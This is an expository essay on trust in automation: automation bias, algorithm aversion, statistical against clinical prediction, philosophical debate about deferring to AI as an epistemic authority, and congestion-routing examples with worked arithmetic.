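# When to trust an automated system whose choice conflicts with your expectations

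## What trust in a machine is, and why its choices surprise people

Trust in automation is a person's willingness to depend on a machine for something that matters to them. Engineers and psychologists have studied it since the 1970s, at first among people who ran industrial plants or flew aircraft, and more recently among people who use artificial intelligence (AI). The machine may be an autopilot, a program that reads X-rays, a navigation app or a chatbot. Trust rarely comes up until the machine does something its user doesn't expect, such as picking a route that looks slower, proposing a diagnosis that the doctor had ruled out, or refusing a request that seemed harmless. The user must then accept the machine's choice or override it, usually before anyone can tell whether that choice was right.

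### Trust and reliance

Researchers on automation mostly use two definitions of trust. The older one comes from the study of people at work. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as one party's willingness to be vulnerable to what another party does. The trusting party expects the other to do a particular thing that matters, and accepts the risk whether or not it can monitor or control the other. The paper distinguished trust from predictability, which earlier writers had often merged with it, because knowing what someone will do is not enough to trust them. For example, a manager who always punishes the bearer of bad news is predictable, so no employee will risk bringing him any.

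Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in automation*, reviewed research on trust between people and applied it to machines. They define trust as the attitude that an agent, human or automated, will help a person reach their goals when the situation is uncertain and the person is vulnerable. In their account, beliefs about the machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to behaviour if circumstances allow. Mayer and colleagues define trust as the willingness to act, which comes one step after the attitude. The difference is small for most purposes, so "trust" can refer to what the two definitions share, which is a user's willingness to depend on a system when the outcome is uncertain and the user could be harmed.

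Reliance means acting on a system's output, whatever the user feels about it. Trust and reliance don't always occur together. Lee and See mention operators who trust an automatic controller and intend to use it, but have no time to switch it on. And a driver lost in a foreign city may follow an app she thinks poorly of because she has nothing better.

A questionnaire about trust is thus a weak guide to whether people will rely on a system, and a weaker one to whether they will do so at the right moments. Researchers use the term "appropriate reliance" for following the system when it is right and overriding it when it is wrong. A user who accepts every recommendation from a very accurate system will do well, but Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, do not count this as appropriate reliance, since the user has not told good advice from bad. They searched for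 experiments that measured appropriate reliance directly and found 22 among 729 search results. The experimenters had not settled on a common measure, and in 20 of the 22 experiments the participants were novices, so the results may not carry over to pilots or surgeons.

### What trust rests on

Lee and See sort the information that can support trust into three kinds. Performance is how reliably and ably the machine serves the user's goals, and how well it has done so in the past. Process is how the machine works, especially whether its algorithms suit the situation. Purpose is why its designers built it, and whether the user is using it for that purpose. These correspond roughly to the ability, integrity and benevolence that people look for in one another.

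Users reason from one ground for trust to another. After a long run of good results, a user may infer that the method is sound without having seen it. A surprising choice upsets that inference because the user's idea of how the machine works failed to predict it, even though the machine's record is as good as before. Lee and See report that trust based on a single ground tends to be fragile, and that trust based on an understanding of motives survives better than trust based on performance alone. These findings come from studies of relations between people, however, and Lee and See acknowledge that it is hard to extend them to machines.

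They consider trust good when it matches the machine's real capability, and they call this match calibration. Overtrust exceeds that capability, and distrust falls short of it. A single overall level of trust is too coarse because capability varies by task and over time. A well-calibrated driver might trust a navigation app on motorways but doubt it on a new housing estate, and everywhere during a flood.

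### Whether people can trust a machine or only rely on it

Mayer and colleagues meant their definition for a party that seems to act "with volition". A navigation app does not obviously qualify, and philosophers disagree about whether people's attitude toward it should be called trust.

Koskinen (2023), in *We have no satisfactory social epistemology of AI-based science*, argues that it is not. The argument is about research, where scientists constantly depend on colleagues' work that they lack the expertise to check. Koskinen starts from the philosopher Annette Baier's distinction between trusting someone, who can then betray us, and merely relying on something, which can only disappoint us. Only an agent who can answer for its choices can betray us. Ordinary instruments raise no problem, because people are responsible for them. Anyone who crosses a bridge, for example, is trusting its engineers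 and builders, who understand the bridge.

Koskinen argues that for many AI programs there is no such person. The philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process essentially opaque to someone when that person's nature makes it impossible for them to know everything relevant about it. Programs that learn from data are often opaque in this way even to their developers. Koskinen's example is a small printed patch, designed by Tom Brown and colleagues, that makes image classifiers label almost any scene a toaster, for reasons that are not entirely clear. Koskinen concludes that scientists who use such programs rely on them blindly, which leaves a gap in the chain of accountable people that supports trust in science.

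Ortmann (2025), in *Of Opaque Oracles*, replies with the counterexample of AlphaFold2, a neural network that predicts protein structures. Nobody can say everything the network learned in training. Ortmann argues that relying on it requires reliability but not trust in the thick, moral sense. Empirical tests must have convincingly established the network's reliability for the context in question, and trustworthy researchers must have carried out those tests properly.

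Juan Durán and Nico Formanek had already defended a similar position about computer simulations, called computational reliabilism. *Beyond transparency* (2025) extends it to algorithms in general and sorts the signs of reliability into three groups: technical performance, the scientific practice around the algorithm, and the social process by which a community comes to regard it as reliable. Koskinen accepts that Durán and Formanek describe well how scientists work, but objects that their account leaves out who is responsible. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) answers that developers can bear responsibility for a system they do not fully understand, since some uncertainty about conclusions is unavoidable even in science done entirely by humans.

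Whether trust in an AI system can be justified is still disputed. Robertson (2025), in *AI, Trust and Reliability*, largely agrees that a sound inductive basis, roughly a good enough track record, can justify trust in a system nobody can explain. *Foundation models for research* (2025) reserves trust for people and their organisations and allows only reliance on AI, to keep it clear who is accountable for mistakes.

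This disagreement is partly about what "trust" means. People trust apps every day in Lee and See's looser sense, but cannot in Koskinen's more demanding one. Koskinen and Ortmann are closer in practice than they first appear, because both direct the user to people, either the engineers who understand the system or the testers who have measured it. Ortmann's example is a favourable one, though, because a laboratory can determine a protein's structure and compare it with the prediction. Many of the machine choices that people dispute cannot be checked this way. For example, when a patient receives one treatment, no one can observe how the same patient would have done on the other.

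### Relying too much and too little

People can rely on a machine too much or too little, and the field calls these errors misuse and disuse, terms that come from Parasuraman and Riley (1997). Misuse leads people to stop monitoring the machine or to make biased decisions. Disuse is neglect of a machine that would have helped. Lee and See give examples of both. In 1995 the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the crew did not step in before the ship ran aground. In some paper mills, operators rejected automatic controllers and lost much of the benefit.

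False alarms are a common cause of disuse, and Parasuraman and Riley trace many of them to designers who overlooked how rare the danger is. Suppose a fault occurs on one flight in a thousand, and a sensor that never misses it also sounds falsely on one flight in a hundred. Over a thousand flights, the crew will hear about ten false alarms and one real one. They naturally get used to ignoring the alarm, which is dangerous when the fault is real. Parasuraman and Riley also describe automation abuse, in which designers and managers automate a task without regard for how this affects the people left to supervise it.

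Automation bias is one of two psychological tendencies that lead users to make these errors. It means following a system's cue, or relying on its silence, despite available evidence to the contrary. In *Automation*, a report to NASA, Skitka distinguishes two forms. In an omission error, people miss a problem because the system did not flag it. In a commission error, they follow a wrong instruction, either without checking it or even though other instruments contradict it. Students in a simulated flight task often made the second error, following about four out of six false instructions even though they had learned that their gauges were always accurate.

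Algorithm aversion is the opposite tendency, to reject a system's advice even though the system does better than the person. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015), in *Algorithm Aversion*, found it especially in people who had watched the algorithm perform, even when they had seen it beat a human forecaster. They attribute this to people losing confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake. Romeo and Conti (2025), in *Exploring automation bias in human–AI collaboration*, treat the two tendencies as opposite failures of calibration. They also note that as a system grows more accurate, its users trust it more and check it less, so the remaining errors are more likely to get through.

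### Four reasons for a surprising choice

An automation surprise is an action by an automated system that its user did not expect. The term comes from aviation, where flight crews would expect the autopilot to do one thing and find it doing another. The cause could be a failed sensor, a poor display, or a pilot's mistaken idea of how the system worked, so calling an event an automation surprise does not assign fault. These surprises can have at least four causes.

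A driver is going home along the main road she uses every day. Her navigation app directs her onto a residential street that is longer and full of speed bumps.

The app may have information that she lacks. For example, a lorry may have broken down two kilometres ahead, and the phones in the cars behind it may have stopped moving. To decide whether to trust the app, she needs to know how things turned out when she and the app chose different roads. On most evenings they would choose the same road, and those trips don't help her decide whose judgment to prefer.

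Or she may have private information, a relevant fact that the system does not have. For example, she may know that the street closes on Thursdays for a market. Whether she should trust the app's route then depends on whether the closure is among the app's inputs and how sure she is of the day, much more than on the app's average record, however good. The app may already account for the closure, since it could have detected it from the absence of moving cars.

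The app may be faulty, or it may be working in conditions it was not tested in. For example, its map may be out of date, its position may be off by one street, or snow may have made the side roads impassable. A good record can mislead the driver in these cases because it comes from other conditions. Test results from similar conditions would help her more, as would a second source that does not share the app's fault, even just a look through the windscreen.

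Finally, the app may be working as intended, but towards an aim that is not hers. Its operator may be spreading cars over several roads to keep the main one from jamming, which slows her trip but shortens the average one. The aim could also be the operator's profit. She would need to know what the designers set the app to minimise and, if they say it serves other drivers, whether measurements confirm it. Proof that the app predicts travel times accurately would not help her, because its accuracy is not in question.

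Lee and See's grounds for trust fit three of these cases fairly well. A record of performance is relevant to the broken-down lorry, knowledge of the process to the outdated map, and knowledge of the purpose to the diverted traffic. The market case is different because the missing evidence is about the driver and how good her own information is. The causes can also combine, as when an app that spreads traffic uses an old map. The instruction on the screen looks the same in every case, and following it may not show whether it was right. If she takes the side street and gets home in twenty-five minutes, she still does not know how long the main road would have taken.

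## What a disagreement between person and machine shows

A single trip cannot tell a driver whose choice of road was better, but a record of many decisions can, provided that someone learned the right answer each time. The simplest record comes from a yes-or-no task. Suppose a doctor and a program each judge whether 100 patients have a fracture, and later scans show who was right. The program is right about 90 patients and the doctor about 80. Suppose too that their errors are independent, so that the program errs no more often on the patients the doctor gets wrong than on the others. On average, the results will look like this:

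| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Program right | 72 | 18 |
| Program wrong | 8 | 2 |

The program and the doctor disagree about 26 of the 100 patients. The program is right about 18 of these, or 69%, and the doctor is right about the other 8. Both are wrong about 2 more patients, but they agree on those because a yes-or-no question has only one wrong answer. The program is right about 90 patients overall, but the doctor agreed with it on 72 of those. A doctor who assumes the program has a 90% chance of being right when it contradicts her is therefore overestimating it.

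The difference between 18 and 8 equals the difference between 90 and 80, and the same is true of any such record. Each party's accuracy is the share of cases that both get right plus the share that it alone gets right. Subtracting one accuracy from the other cancels the share that both get right, leaving the difference between the shares that each alone gets right.

That subtraction doesn't require the errors to be independent, which matters because a blurred image may mislead both doctor and program. Suppose the program is right about 90 of 100 patients and the doctor about 80. If the program errs only on patients about whom the doctor also errs, they disagree about 10 patients and the program is right about all of them. If their errors never coincide, they disagree about 30 and the program is right about 20. The program is therefore right in at least two-thirds of their disagreements. In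 general, its share is one half plus the gap in accuracy divided by twice the rate of disagreement.

### When the more accurate party is the wrong one to follow

Most diagnoses have more than two possible answers, so the program and the doctor can disagree and both be wrong. Suppose that on a harder task the program diagnoses half the patients correctly and the doctor 40%, again with independent errors. Of 100 patients, only the program is right for 30, only the doctor for 20, and neither for 30. If their wrong answers always differ, they disagree on 80 patients, and the program is right for fewer than four in ten of those. The program is still a better guide than the doctor, but another test may be more useful than choosing between them.

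The advice can also reverse when one kind of mistake does more harm than the other. If the program is right in 18 disagreements and the doctor in 8, always following the program leads to 8 mistakes and always overriding it leads to 18. Following is better only if wrongly following the program does less than 2.25 times as much harm as wrongly overriding it.

How reliable the program must be before a doctor should follow it depends on the direction of the disagreement. Suppose missing a cancer is ten times as bad as ordering a needless biopsy. If the program calls a lump harmless and the doctor suspects cancer, she should follow the program only if it is right in more than ten out of eleven such disagreements, or about 91%. If the program indicates cancer and she doubts it, she should follow it if it is right in more than one out of eleven. The program may also be right more often in one kind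 of disagreement than in the other, so it makes sense to count them separately.

The count may be too small to rely on, since only 26 of the hundred patients bear on the conflict. If doctor and program were equally likely to be right in each disagreement, a split at least as lopsided as 18 to 8 would turn up about 8% of the time. With twice as many patients and the same proportions, that figure falls below 1%. A hospital that reports only its program's accuracy over thousands of scans may have very few disagreements with a known outcome.

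### Statistical against clinical prediction

For about a century, simple formulas have been more accurate than experts on a large class of questions. The psychologist Paul Meehl collected the early evidence in *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction* (1954). *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reviews this evidence, beginning with a parole study published by the sociologist Ernest Burgess in 1928. Burgess scored Illinois prisoners on 21 factors, such as age and whether they had ever held a job, giving one point for each favourable factor. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

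Burgess also compared the score with the forecasts of two prison psychiatrists. Of the men the psychiatrists thought unlikely to break parole, they were right about 85% and 80%, and the score was right about 86%. Of those they thought likely to break it, they were right about 30% and 51%, and the score was right about 51%. The psychiatrists could answer "uncertain", while the score gave a forecast for every man.

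Two later reviews found the same pattern on a larger scale. In the 136 comparisons reviewed by Grove and colleagues (2000), the mechanical method was at least five percentage points more accurate in 46%, the two were about level in 48%, and the clinicians were clearly better in fewer than 6%. Of the 48 comparisons reviewed by Ægisdóttir and colleagues (2006), 52% favoured the statistical method and 10% the clinicians. These figures compare overall accuracy. How often the formula is right in a disagreement also depends on how often disagreements occur. If a formula is five percentage points more accurate than a clinician on a yes-or-no task, it is right in 60% of disagreements when they differ on a quarter of cases, and in 75% when they differ on a tenth.

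Recht argues that the result is close to inevitable under Meehl's rules: the question has a short list of possible answers, the clinician and the formula receive the same data, and only average success counts. Suppose that 70% of the prisoners whose files look the same reoffend. A formula that predicts "will reoffend" for all of them is right 70% of the time. A psychiatrist who has only the files, and who makes that prediction for 70% of the prisoners and clears the rest, is right 58% of the time. As long as the future resembles the past, nobody can beat the formula on average without information that is missing from the file.

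Meehl knew that clinicians sometimes have information that an actuarial table lacks, and gave a now-standard example. A table shows that Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, but this Friday he has a broken leg. Anyone who knows about the leg will put the chance of his going near zero. Suppose that in cases like this the person is right 90% of the time and the system 50%. If their errors are independent, the person alone is right in 45% of cases and the system alone in 5%, so the system is right in only 10% of the disagreements.

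This would hardly show in the system's overall record. If one case in twenty were a broken-leg case, the system could still be right in 90% of all cases and the person in 80%. Roughly one disagreement in ten would then involve such a case.

*Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making* (2024) argues that the decision to automate should depend on whether a person's judgment would improve the best algorithm available, rather than on which of the two is more accurate. A person who is less accurate overall can still improve the algorithm. The paper's example is emergency triage, where staff can have information about a patient that is not in the data. Bail judges, who see the defendant as well as the file, are another case, which economists have measured.

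People may also see exceptions to a formula where there are none. Dawes, Faust and Meehl concluded in 1989 that clinicians usually failed to beat the formula even when they had extra information, according to *The Subtlety of Optimal Paternalism in a Population with Bounded Rationality* (2024). That paper cautions that studies of yes-or-no forecasts show little about how well clinicians or formulas estimate probabilities. A doctor needs the probability of cancer to weigh the risk of missing it against the harm of a needless biopsy.

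Suppose the system is right in 10% of disagreements when the person's special fact is real and relevant, and in the usual 69% when it isn't. If the two possible mistakes are equally bad, overriding the system is the better choice when more than about a third of the claimed exceptions are genuine. Different figures would change that threshold. Meehl proposed keeping score of clinicians' hunches. Once a clinician's hunch leads to a definite forecast, he wrote, "we can check up on him actuarially". A hospital could do this by recording each override, the reason for it and the outcome.

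### Whether to replace your own reasons

Philosophers discuss the same choice in terms of epistemic authority, meaning a source in a much better position than you to know the truth in some field. Jäger (2022), in *Epistemic Authority*, a survey of the debate, notes that a narrow lead is not enough. We would not normally call someone who is right 80% of the time an authority for someone who is right 78% of the time. If their errors were independent, the better of the two would be right in only 53% of their yes-or-no disagreements.

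Linda Zagzebski, drawing on Joseph Raz's work on political authority, holds that an authority's belief should replace your own reasons on the matter rather than be added to them. The main support for this view, known as preemptionism, is the track-record argument. An authority is right more often than you are, so if you always adopt its view, your error rate falls to the authority's. If you let your own judgment back in, your error rate rises again. For example, the doctor with the 90% program is right about 90 patients in 100 if she follows it in every disagreement, but only 85 if she follows it in a random half of them.

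But she need not choose at random. In the example with one broken leg in twenty cases, a person who follows her own judgment in the broken-leg cases and the system in all the others is right 92% of the time, more often than either alone. The track-record argument shows that a less accurate person does better to defer always than never, but not that deferring always is better than deferring selectively. The case for preemption therefore depends on whether people can recognize the cases in which they should not defer.

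Their confidence may help them do so. Suppose the program is 90% accurate whichever answer is correct, and its errors are independent of the doctor's. By Bayes' rule, its report should multiply the odds on its answer by nine. If she was 80% sure of the opposite answer, odds of 4 to 1 against the program's answer become 9 to 4 in favour, which is 69% again. If she was 99% sure, odds of 99 to 1 against become 11 to 1 against, and she should keep her view. Strict preemption would make her 90% confident in the program's answer in both cases. Jäger reports a more general result, worked out with Nicholas Shackel, that Bayesian updating conflicts with preemption except in special cases. All this assumes that her confidence is accurate. If she is wrong in one in five of the cases where she feels 99% sure, she should use 80% for those cases instead.

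Another objection in Jäger's survey is that authorities may not have considered your reasons. When the logician Józef Bocheński was training as a pilot, he calculated that he should cross a certain point at 9,500 feet. His instructor, who had flown the route many times, told him 5,500 feet was enough, gave him a different course, and took off without explaining. Bocheński followed, although he had good reasons for his own plan and couldn't tell whether the instructor had considered them.

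Preemptionists reply that an authority has usually considered a layperson's own reasons already, so a layperson who adds them to the authority's verdict counts them twice. This is a fair worry if a driver remembers that a street closes for a market and her app's data already includes the closure. Jäger doubts that anyone has spelled the reply out properly, and it clearly depends on the case. Jan Constantin and Thomas Grundmann offer a different defence. If an astronomer predicts that a comet will be visible, and you look up at a clear sky and see nothing, they allow you to trust your own eyes because the question no longer falls within the astronomer's special field. Jäger finds it odd that, on this view, the astronomer would lose authority in the same way if you looked up and saw the comet.

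Few critics want to abandon deference altogether. Moderate critics accept preemption when the layperson has no idea of the answer and the authority is known to be very reliable. *Making sense of epistemic authority* (2025) asks what duties we still have towards people who know more than we do if the general thesis is false.

### Four reasons to withhold deference

*Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) applies this debate to machines and argues against preemption. One reason is that a system's opacity and strong record can lead users to assume that it has already taken their reasons into account. Another is that a doctor who drops her own reasoning for an unexplained verdict can no longer use that reasoning to notice a mistake. Lange prefers a total evidence view, in which users treat the system's output as a strong reason and weigh it with their other reasons. In practice, users defer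 by default to a system that has proven superior, but withhold or revisit that deference if one of four defeaters (reasons that cancel or weaken the case for deferring) applies.

The first case, which Lange calls domain mismatch, is a question outside the field in which people have validated the system. The second is evidence of systematic bias or recurring errors. The third is a conflicting authority, human or artificial, of comparable reliability. The fourth is novel evidence, meaning that the user has independent reasons that the system plausibly did not consider.

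A driver whose app sends her down a side street could go through this list in a few seconds. Snow that was absent from the app's tests would be a mismatch, and a map that has misplaced her street before would be a recurring error. A traffic report on the radio might count as a conflicting authority, and the market as novel evidence. The list would not help her if the app were sending her the slow way to relieve the main road. All four defeaters are reasons to doubt that an answer is true, and the app could be entirely right about the traffic and still send her that way.

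Novel evidence is the hardest of the four defeaters to apply. The user only has to find it plausible that the system missed something, and a clinician who wrongly believes she has found a broken-leg case finds that plausible too. Lange doesn't say how often such suspicions should prove correct, though a record of past overrides could supply a rate. The rule is also closer to preemption than its name suggests. If no defeater applies, the user defers, and her own reasons no longer count. That may be sensible, since people are probably better at noticing that a case is unusual than at combining odds in their heads.

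Lange thinks that few current systems easily meet the conditions for default deference, which include sustained accuracy, continuing checks and some way for users to notice a defeater. Narrow programs for reading medical images come closest, if they have gone through rigorous clinical validation. Some distrust is also rational on this view, since a user who has seen no evidence that a system is superior has no reason to defer to it. Lange also expects users who look for defeaters to keep their skills, but does not test this prediction in the paper.

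### Whether a machine can be an authority

Lange's argument applies only if a machine can be an epistemic authority. Lange thinks some AI systems may qualify, because they give reliable advice, outperform human experts in certain fields and relate to their users much as experts relate to laypeople. The philosopher Rico Hauswald also defends the idea, in a functional sense. *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026) gives the core of the case, that people's relation to AI resembles their relation to human authorities because both involve unequal knowledge, opacity and deference. Bell (2026), in *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, sets out Hauswald's definition. An authority is anything that indicates the truth strongly enough that you should believe accordingly, even if it has no beliefs and doesn't intend to communicate anything.

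Bell objects that this definition is too broad. Tree rings are a very good indication of a tree's age, so they would count as an authority on it, and authority would mean only reliability.

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine (2024), in *Experts or Authorities?*, reject the idea that high accuracy alone makes a system an expert and obliges people to rely on it. They hold that expertise requires understanding and intellectual abilities that AI systems lack. In their view, a person who has properly made a system part of her own work can form a hybrid agent with it, and this hybrid can be both an expert and an authority. According to *New Publication*, a notice about the paper from the Institute of Biomedical Ethics and History of Medicine, AI can still hold weak authority in certain contexts.

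Boisseau (2026), in *Expertise, opacity, and trust in AI systems*, criticized the analogy between AI and human experts, especially the idea that laypeople may trust both blindly because both are "black boxes" to them. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, replied that the analogy was meant to show that AI can be a source of authority and trust, not to prove that AI is an expert. They also suggest that the same thing can be both a scientific instrument and an expert.

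Someone facing a particular disagreement does not need to settle many of these questions about authority. Bell points out that a broader definition of authority does not determine which of two conflicting AI systems to believe. Bell suggests asking the same questions about the system as about a human witness, such as how good its record is, whether other sources agree and what interests might bias it. The comparison should stop where a difference between machines and people affects the answer. If authority belongs to the doctor and program together, as Ferrario and colleagues propose, the accuracy to measure is that of the pair, which could be higher or lower than the program's own.

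### Reliability without transparency

According to Juan Durán's computational reliabilism, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, even if nobody can explain it. On this view, a user can defer to a reliable system without an explanation. In *Beyond transparency*, Durán compares the algorithm with a microscope, whose users rely on the laws of optics, trained observers and a community that can reject bad observations.

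Durán asks for more than a good score. His example is a program that Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang built in 2016 to tell criminals from other people by their faces. They trained it on more than 1,850 identity photographs, and it scored 0.954 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing. The score is the chance that the program ranks a random criminal's photograph above a random non-criminal's, though Durán reads it as about 95% correct. When Wu and Zhang retrained the program with randomly assigned labels, its accuracy fell to 48%, which suggested that the original program had found a real pattern in the photographs.

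Durán concludes that there was still no justification for believing from facial features that anyone was a criminal. People can produce high accuracy by selecting the data and tuning the settings. Transparency would not have helped, because a list of the facial distances behind each output explains it without giving anyone a reason to believe it. Durán defines reliability as a tendency to give true outputs over an appropriate range of cases, and a good record so far is only part of the evidence for it. *In Defence of Post-hoc Explainability* (2024) nevertheless describes Durán's view as frequentist, which would tie it more closely to the record.

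Arithmetic supports Durán's caution. About four in ten of the photographs showed people whom the police wanted or the courts had convicted. Suppose the program really were right about 95% of criminals and 95% of everyone else, and a shop used it on a crowd in which one person in a hundred was a criminal. Only about 16% of the people it flagged would be criminals. A guard who presumed everyone innocent would therefore be right in about 84% of disagreements with the program, even though it had done very well in its test.

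Schmidt, Putora and Fijten (2025), in *The Epistemic Cost of Opacity*, argue that even when a system is reliable, its opacity undermines doctors' knowledge if the stakes are high. This concern partly fits Durán's picture, because higher stakes can raise the accuracy that a user should demand. Opacity is also a problem in disagreements, because a doctor who cannot see what information a program used cannot tell whether it missed the broken leg. She must find out another way, for example from a list of the program's inputs.

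### Whether it is wrong to defer against your own evidence

Under preemption, people would sometimes follow a machine against evidence they have examined themselves. Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx (2026), in *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?*, argue that in high-stakes decisions this is a moral failure. They distinguish it, as strong automation bias, from weak automation bias, in which the user follows the system without consulting accessible evidence against it. They regard the weak form as negligence. Evidence counts as accessible only if someone in that role could recognise the conflict with reasonable effort, so an operator with an impossible workload has neither bias.

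Jovchevski and colleagues' main example of strong automation bias is an experiment by Rosbach and colleagues (2025), in which 28 pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in images with and without an AI system. In 67 of 560 assisted estimates, the experts replaced their own figure with a conflicting one from the AI. The change improved 29 estimates and worsened 38, and Jovchevski and colleagues count those 38 as strong automation bias.

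A reviewer of Jovchevski and colleagues' paper objected that some of this deference may have been rational, because an expert who is unsure of her estimate and has seen the system do well may have good reason to prefer its answer. The researchers reply that trust is excessive when it exceeds what the system's real capabilities warrant, however confident or unsure the user feels. They judge this by whether the resulting decisions were correct.

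This reply is too broad if it applies to single decisions. A doctor who follows the 90% program in every disagreement will be wrong in 8 out of 26, and each of those errors would count as bias, although she has no better policy unless she can tell which disagreements the program gets wrong. The pathology figures don't show that the experts' policy was bad either. If switching were neither better nor worse than standing firm, a split at least as uneven as 38 to 29 would occur by chance about a third of the time. The figures also leave out the disagreements in which the experts kept their own estimates.

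Jovchevski and colleagues give a better example, in which an imagined loan officer thinks that an applicant with an irregular but legitimate income is probably creditworthy, though he isn't confident. A scoring system labels her high-risk. The officer knows that the system's data include too few gig workers, but he defers to it because it has usually been accurate. This does look like bias, and his low confidence does not excuse it. It would look like bias even if the applicant later defaulted, because he ignored a known mismatch between the system and the case. That mismatch is the first of Lange's defeaters, and the officer could have recognised it before anyone knew the outcome.

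The moral argument has two parts, and the first concerns autonomy. A radiologist sees that a lung nodule has spiky edges and that the patient has smoked for years, both well-established warning signs. The system classifies the nodule as benign, and she discharges the patient. Jovchevski and colleagues say that she doesn't act autonomously, because she acts against her own belief. They admit that this doesn't cover a radiologist who is unsure and sincerely trusts the system more than herself. In her case, they argue that continuing to trust the system despite repeated errors would show a failure to revise her beliefs, and that workplaces can wear down people's sense that they are entitled to decide.

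The radiologist does seem to be wrong to follow the system, but this can be explained by one mistake being more harmful than the other. If a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless follow-up, she should order the follow-up unless the system is right in more than 91% of such disagreements. The example would test the argument better if the two mistakes were equally bad and she had no reason to think the case unusual. It would then be much less obvious that she wrongs the patient by following the source that is more often right, and a patient might well want her to.

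The argument also appeals to the duty to exercise judgment. Institutions keep a person in charge of grave decisions so that someone will weigh the reasons in the particular case and answer for the result. A system's usual reliability is a reason to trust it, but Jovchevski and colleagues hold that reliability alone cannot justify what the doctor did to this patient. They consider an error made through this kind of deference morally more troubling than the same error by a machine that people had openly put in charge.

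This is the stronger part, but it applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. Jovchevski and colleagues allow that deference can be rational when a system far outperforms people on tasks they cannot check. They also allow a person to follow the system's output after critical reflection, as long as the decision remains her own. A doctor who looked for signs that the case was unusual, found none and followed the better record would seem to meet that standard. They do have good grounds to condemn following the system without looking for such signs, or after finding a defeater.

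Employers can make this harder. In a survey that Jovchevski and colleagues cite, many Canadian judges and lawyers did not think risk-assessment tools especially reliable, but preferred to use them because this reduced the personal and professional risk of their decisions. Better calibration would not change this, because they rely on the tools without much trust in them. Such reliance also wastes the person the institution has kept in charge. A doctor who always defers to the 90% program adds nothing to its accuracy, because she could improve on it only for the 8 patients in 100 about whom she is right and the program is wrong.

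## When a choice costs one user and helps the group

If a navigation app sends a driver on a slower route to reduce traffic on the main road, she needs to know whether the detour helps drivers overall and how much time it adds to her trip.

### Pigou's two roads

The economist Arthur Pigou described the basic problem in 1920. Suppose a thousand drivers travel between two towns each morning by one of two roads. The wide road always takes 60 minutes. The narrow road takes 60 minutes times the share of drivers who use it, so 30 minutes if half use it and 60 if all do. Since the narrow road is never slower, drivers who choose for themselves all end up on it, and all take 60 minutes.

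Now suppose an app sends half the drivers down each road. Those on the wide road still take 60 minutes, those on the narrow road take 30, and the average falls to 45. No other split gives a lower average. A driver who switched from the wide road to the narrow one would save almost 30 minutes, but she would also delay the 500 drivers already there by 0.06 minutes each, a total of 30 minutes.

The app has not made a diverted driver worse off, even though her trip takes half an hour longer than the narrow road would today. That road takes only 30 minutes because the app has kept her and 499 others off it. Without the app, she would have spent 60 minutes there. She can use the road's current time to judge whether she would gain by overriding the app this morning, but whether the app has harmed her depends on how long her trip would have taken without it.

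Diverted drivers can also end up worse off. If the wide road takes 70 minutes, drivers left to themselves still all take the narrow road and arrive in 60. The best split now puts seven-twelfths of them on the narrow road, where they take 35 minutes, and the other five-twelfths on the wide one. The average falls to just under 50 minutes, but the drivers on the wide road arrive ten minutes later than they would have without the app. Everyone gains over a month if the app diverts different people each day, but if it always diverts the same neighbourhood, the people there lose ten minutes every morning.

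### When it is rational to obey a mediator

A driver who knows both of Pigou's roads and cares only about her own time has no reason to obey the app. Aumann (1987), in *Correlated Equilibrium as an Expression of Bayesian Rationality*, describes when a player does have a reason to follow a suggestion. A chance mechanism draws a combination of actions, one for each player, and shows each player only the action suggested to her. The result is a correlated equilibrium if it meets the obedience condition, which requires that no player can gain by departing from her suggestion while the others follow theirs.

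One of Aumann's examples is the game of chicken, in which two drivers approach each other and each can yield or keep going. Your own payoff comes first in each cell:

| | Other yields | Other keeps going |
|---|---|---|
| You yield | 6, 6 | 2, 7 |
| You keep going | 7, 2 | 0, 0 |

If the drivers choose independently and both follow the same strategy, then in equilibrium each keeps going a third of the time and gets 4.67 on average. A mediator can improve on this by picking one of the three outcomes without a crash, with equal probability. If the mediator tells you to keep going, you know it told the other driver to yield, so you get 7 by obeying and 6 by disobeying. If it tells you to yield, the other driver is equally likely to have been told to yield or to keep going. Obeying then gets you 6 or 2, an average of 4, and disobeying gets you 7 or 0, an average of 3.5. Both drivers therefore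 do best to obey, and each gets 5 on average.

The drivers would get 6 each if both always yielded, but a mediator can't achieve this just by advising them. Each driver would know that the other was about to yield, and would keep going to get 7. The best average both drivers can get through advice is 5.25. To reach it, the mediator tells both to yield in half of the cases and only one of them to yield in the other half.

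Obedience also depends on each driver not knowing what the mediator told the other. A driver who learned that the mediator had told both to yield would keep going. The mediator can publish the rule it uses to draw outcomes, but fully explaining a particular recommendation could remove the driver's reason to follow it.

An app can use the same method if it knows something about the roads that drivers don't. With Pigou's original figures, suppose the narrow road is blocked one day in five, when it takes 150 minutes. On blocked days the app sends everyone down the wide road, and on clear days it sends a random half of the drivers that way. Over five days, a typical driver is told to take the wide road three times, once when the narrow road is blocked and twice when it is clear. If she ignored the app on those days and took the narrow road, her trips would take 150, 30 and 30 minutes, an average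 of 70. The wide road takes 60 minutes, so she should follow the app.

The average trip under this app takes 48 minutes. If the app only announced each morning whether the narrow road was blocked, everyone would take that road on clear days and the average would be 60 minutes, the same as with no information. *Reducing Congestion Through Information Design* (Das, Kamenica and Mirka, 2025) shows more generally that well-designed information can reduce congestion and raise welfare. Advice may still fall short of what a planner with full control could achieve, and *Information design in Bayesian routing games* (2023) measures that shortfall.

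The calculation depends on what the driver believes. If she thinks the narrow road is blocked only one day in ten, she will expect to average about 52 minutes by ignoring the app, so she will override it. *Robust Information Design with Heterogeneous Beliefs in Bayesian Congestion Games* (2026) is about how to design recommendations for users whose beliefs differ.

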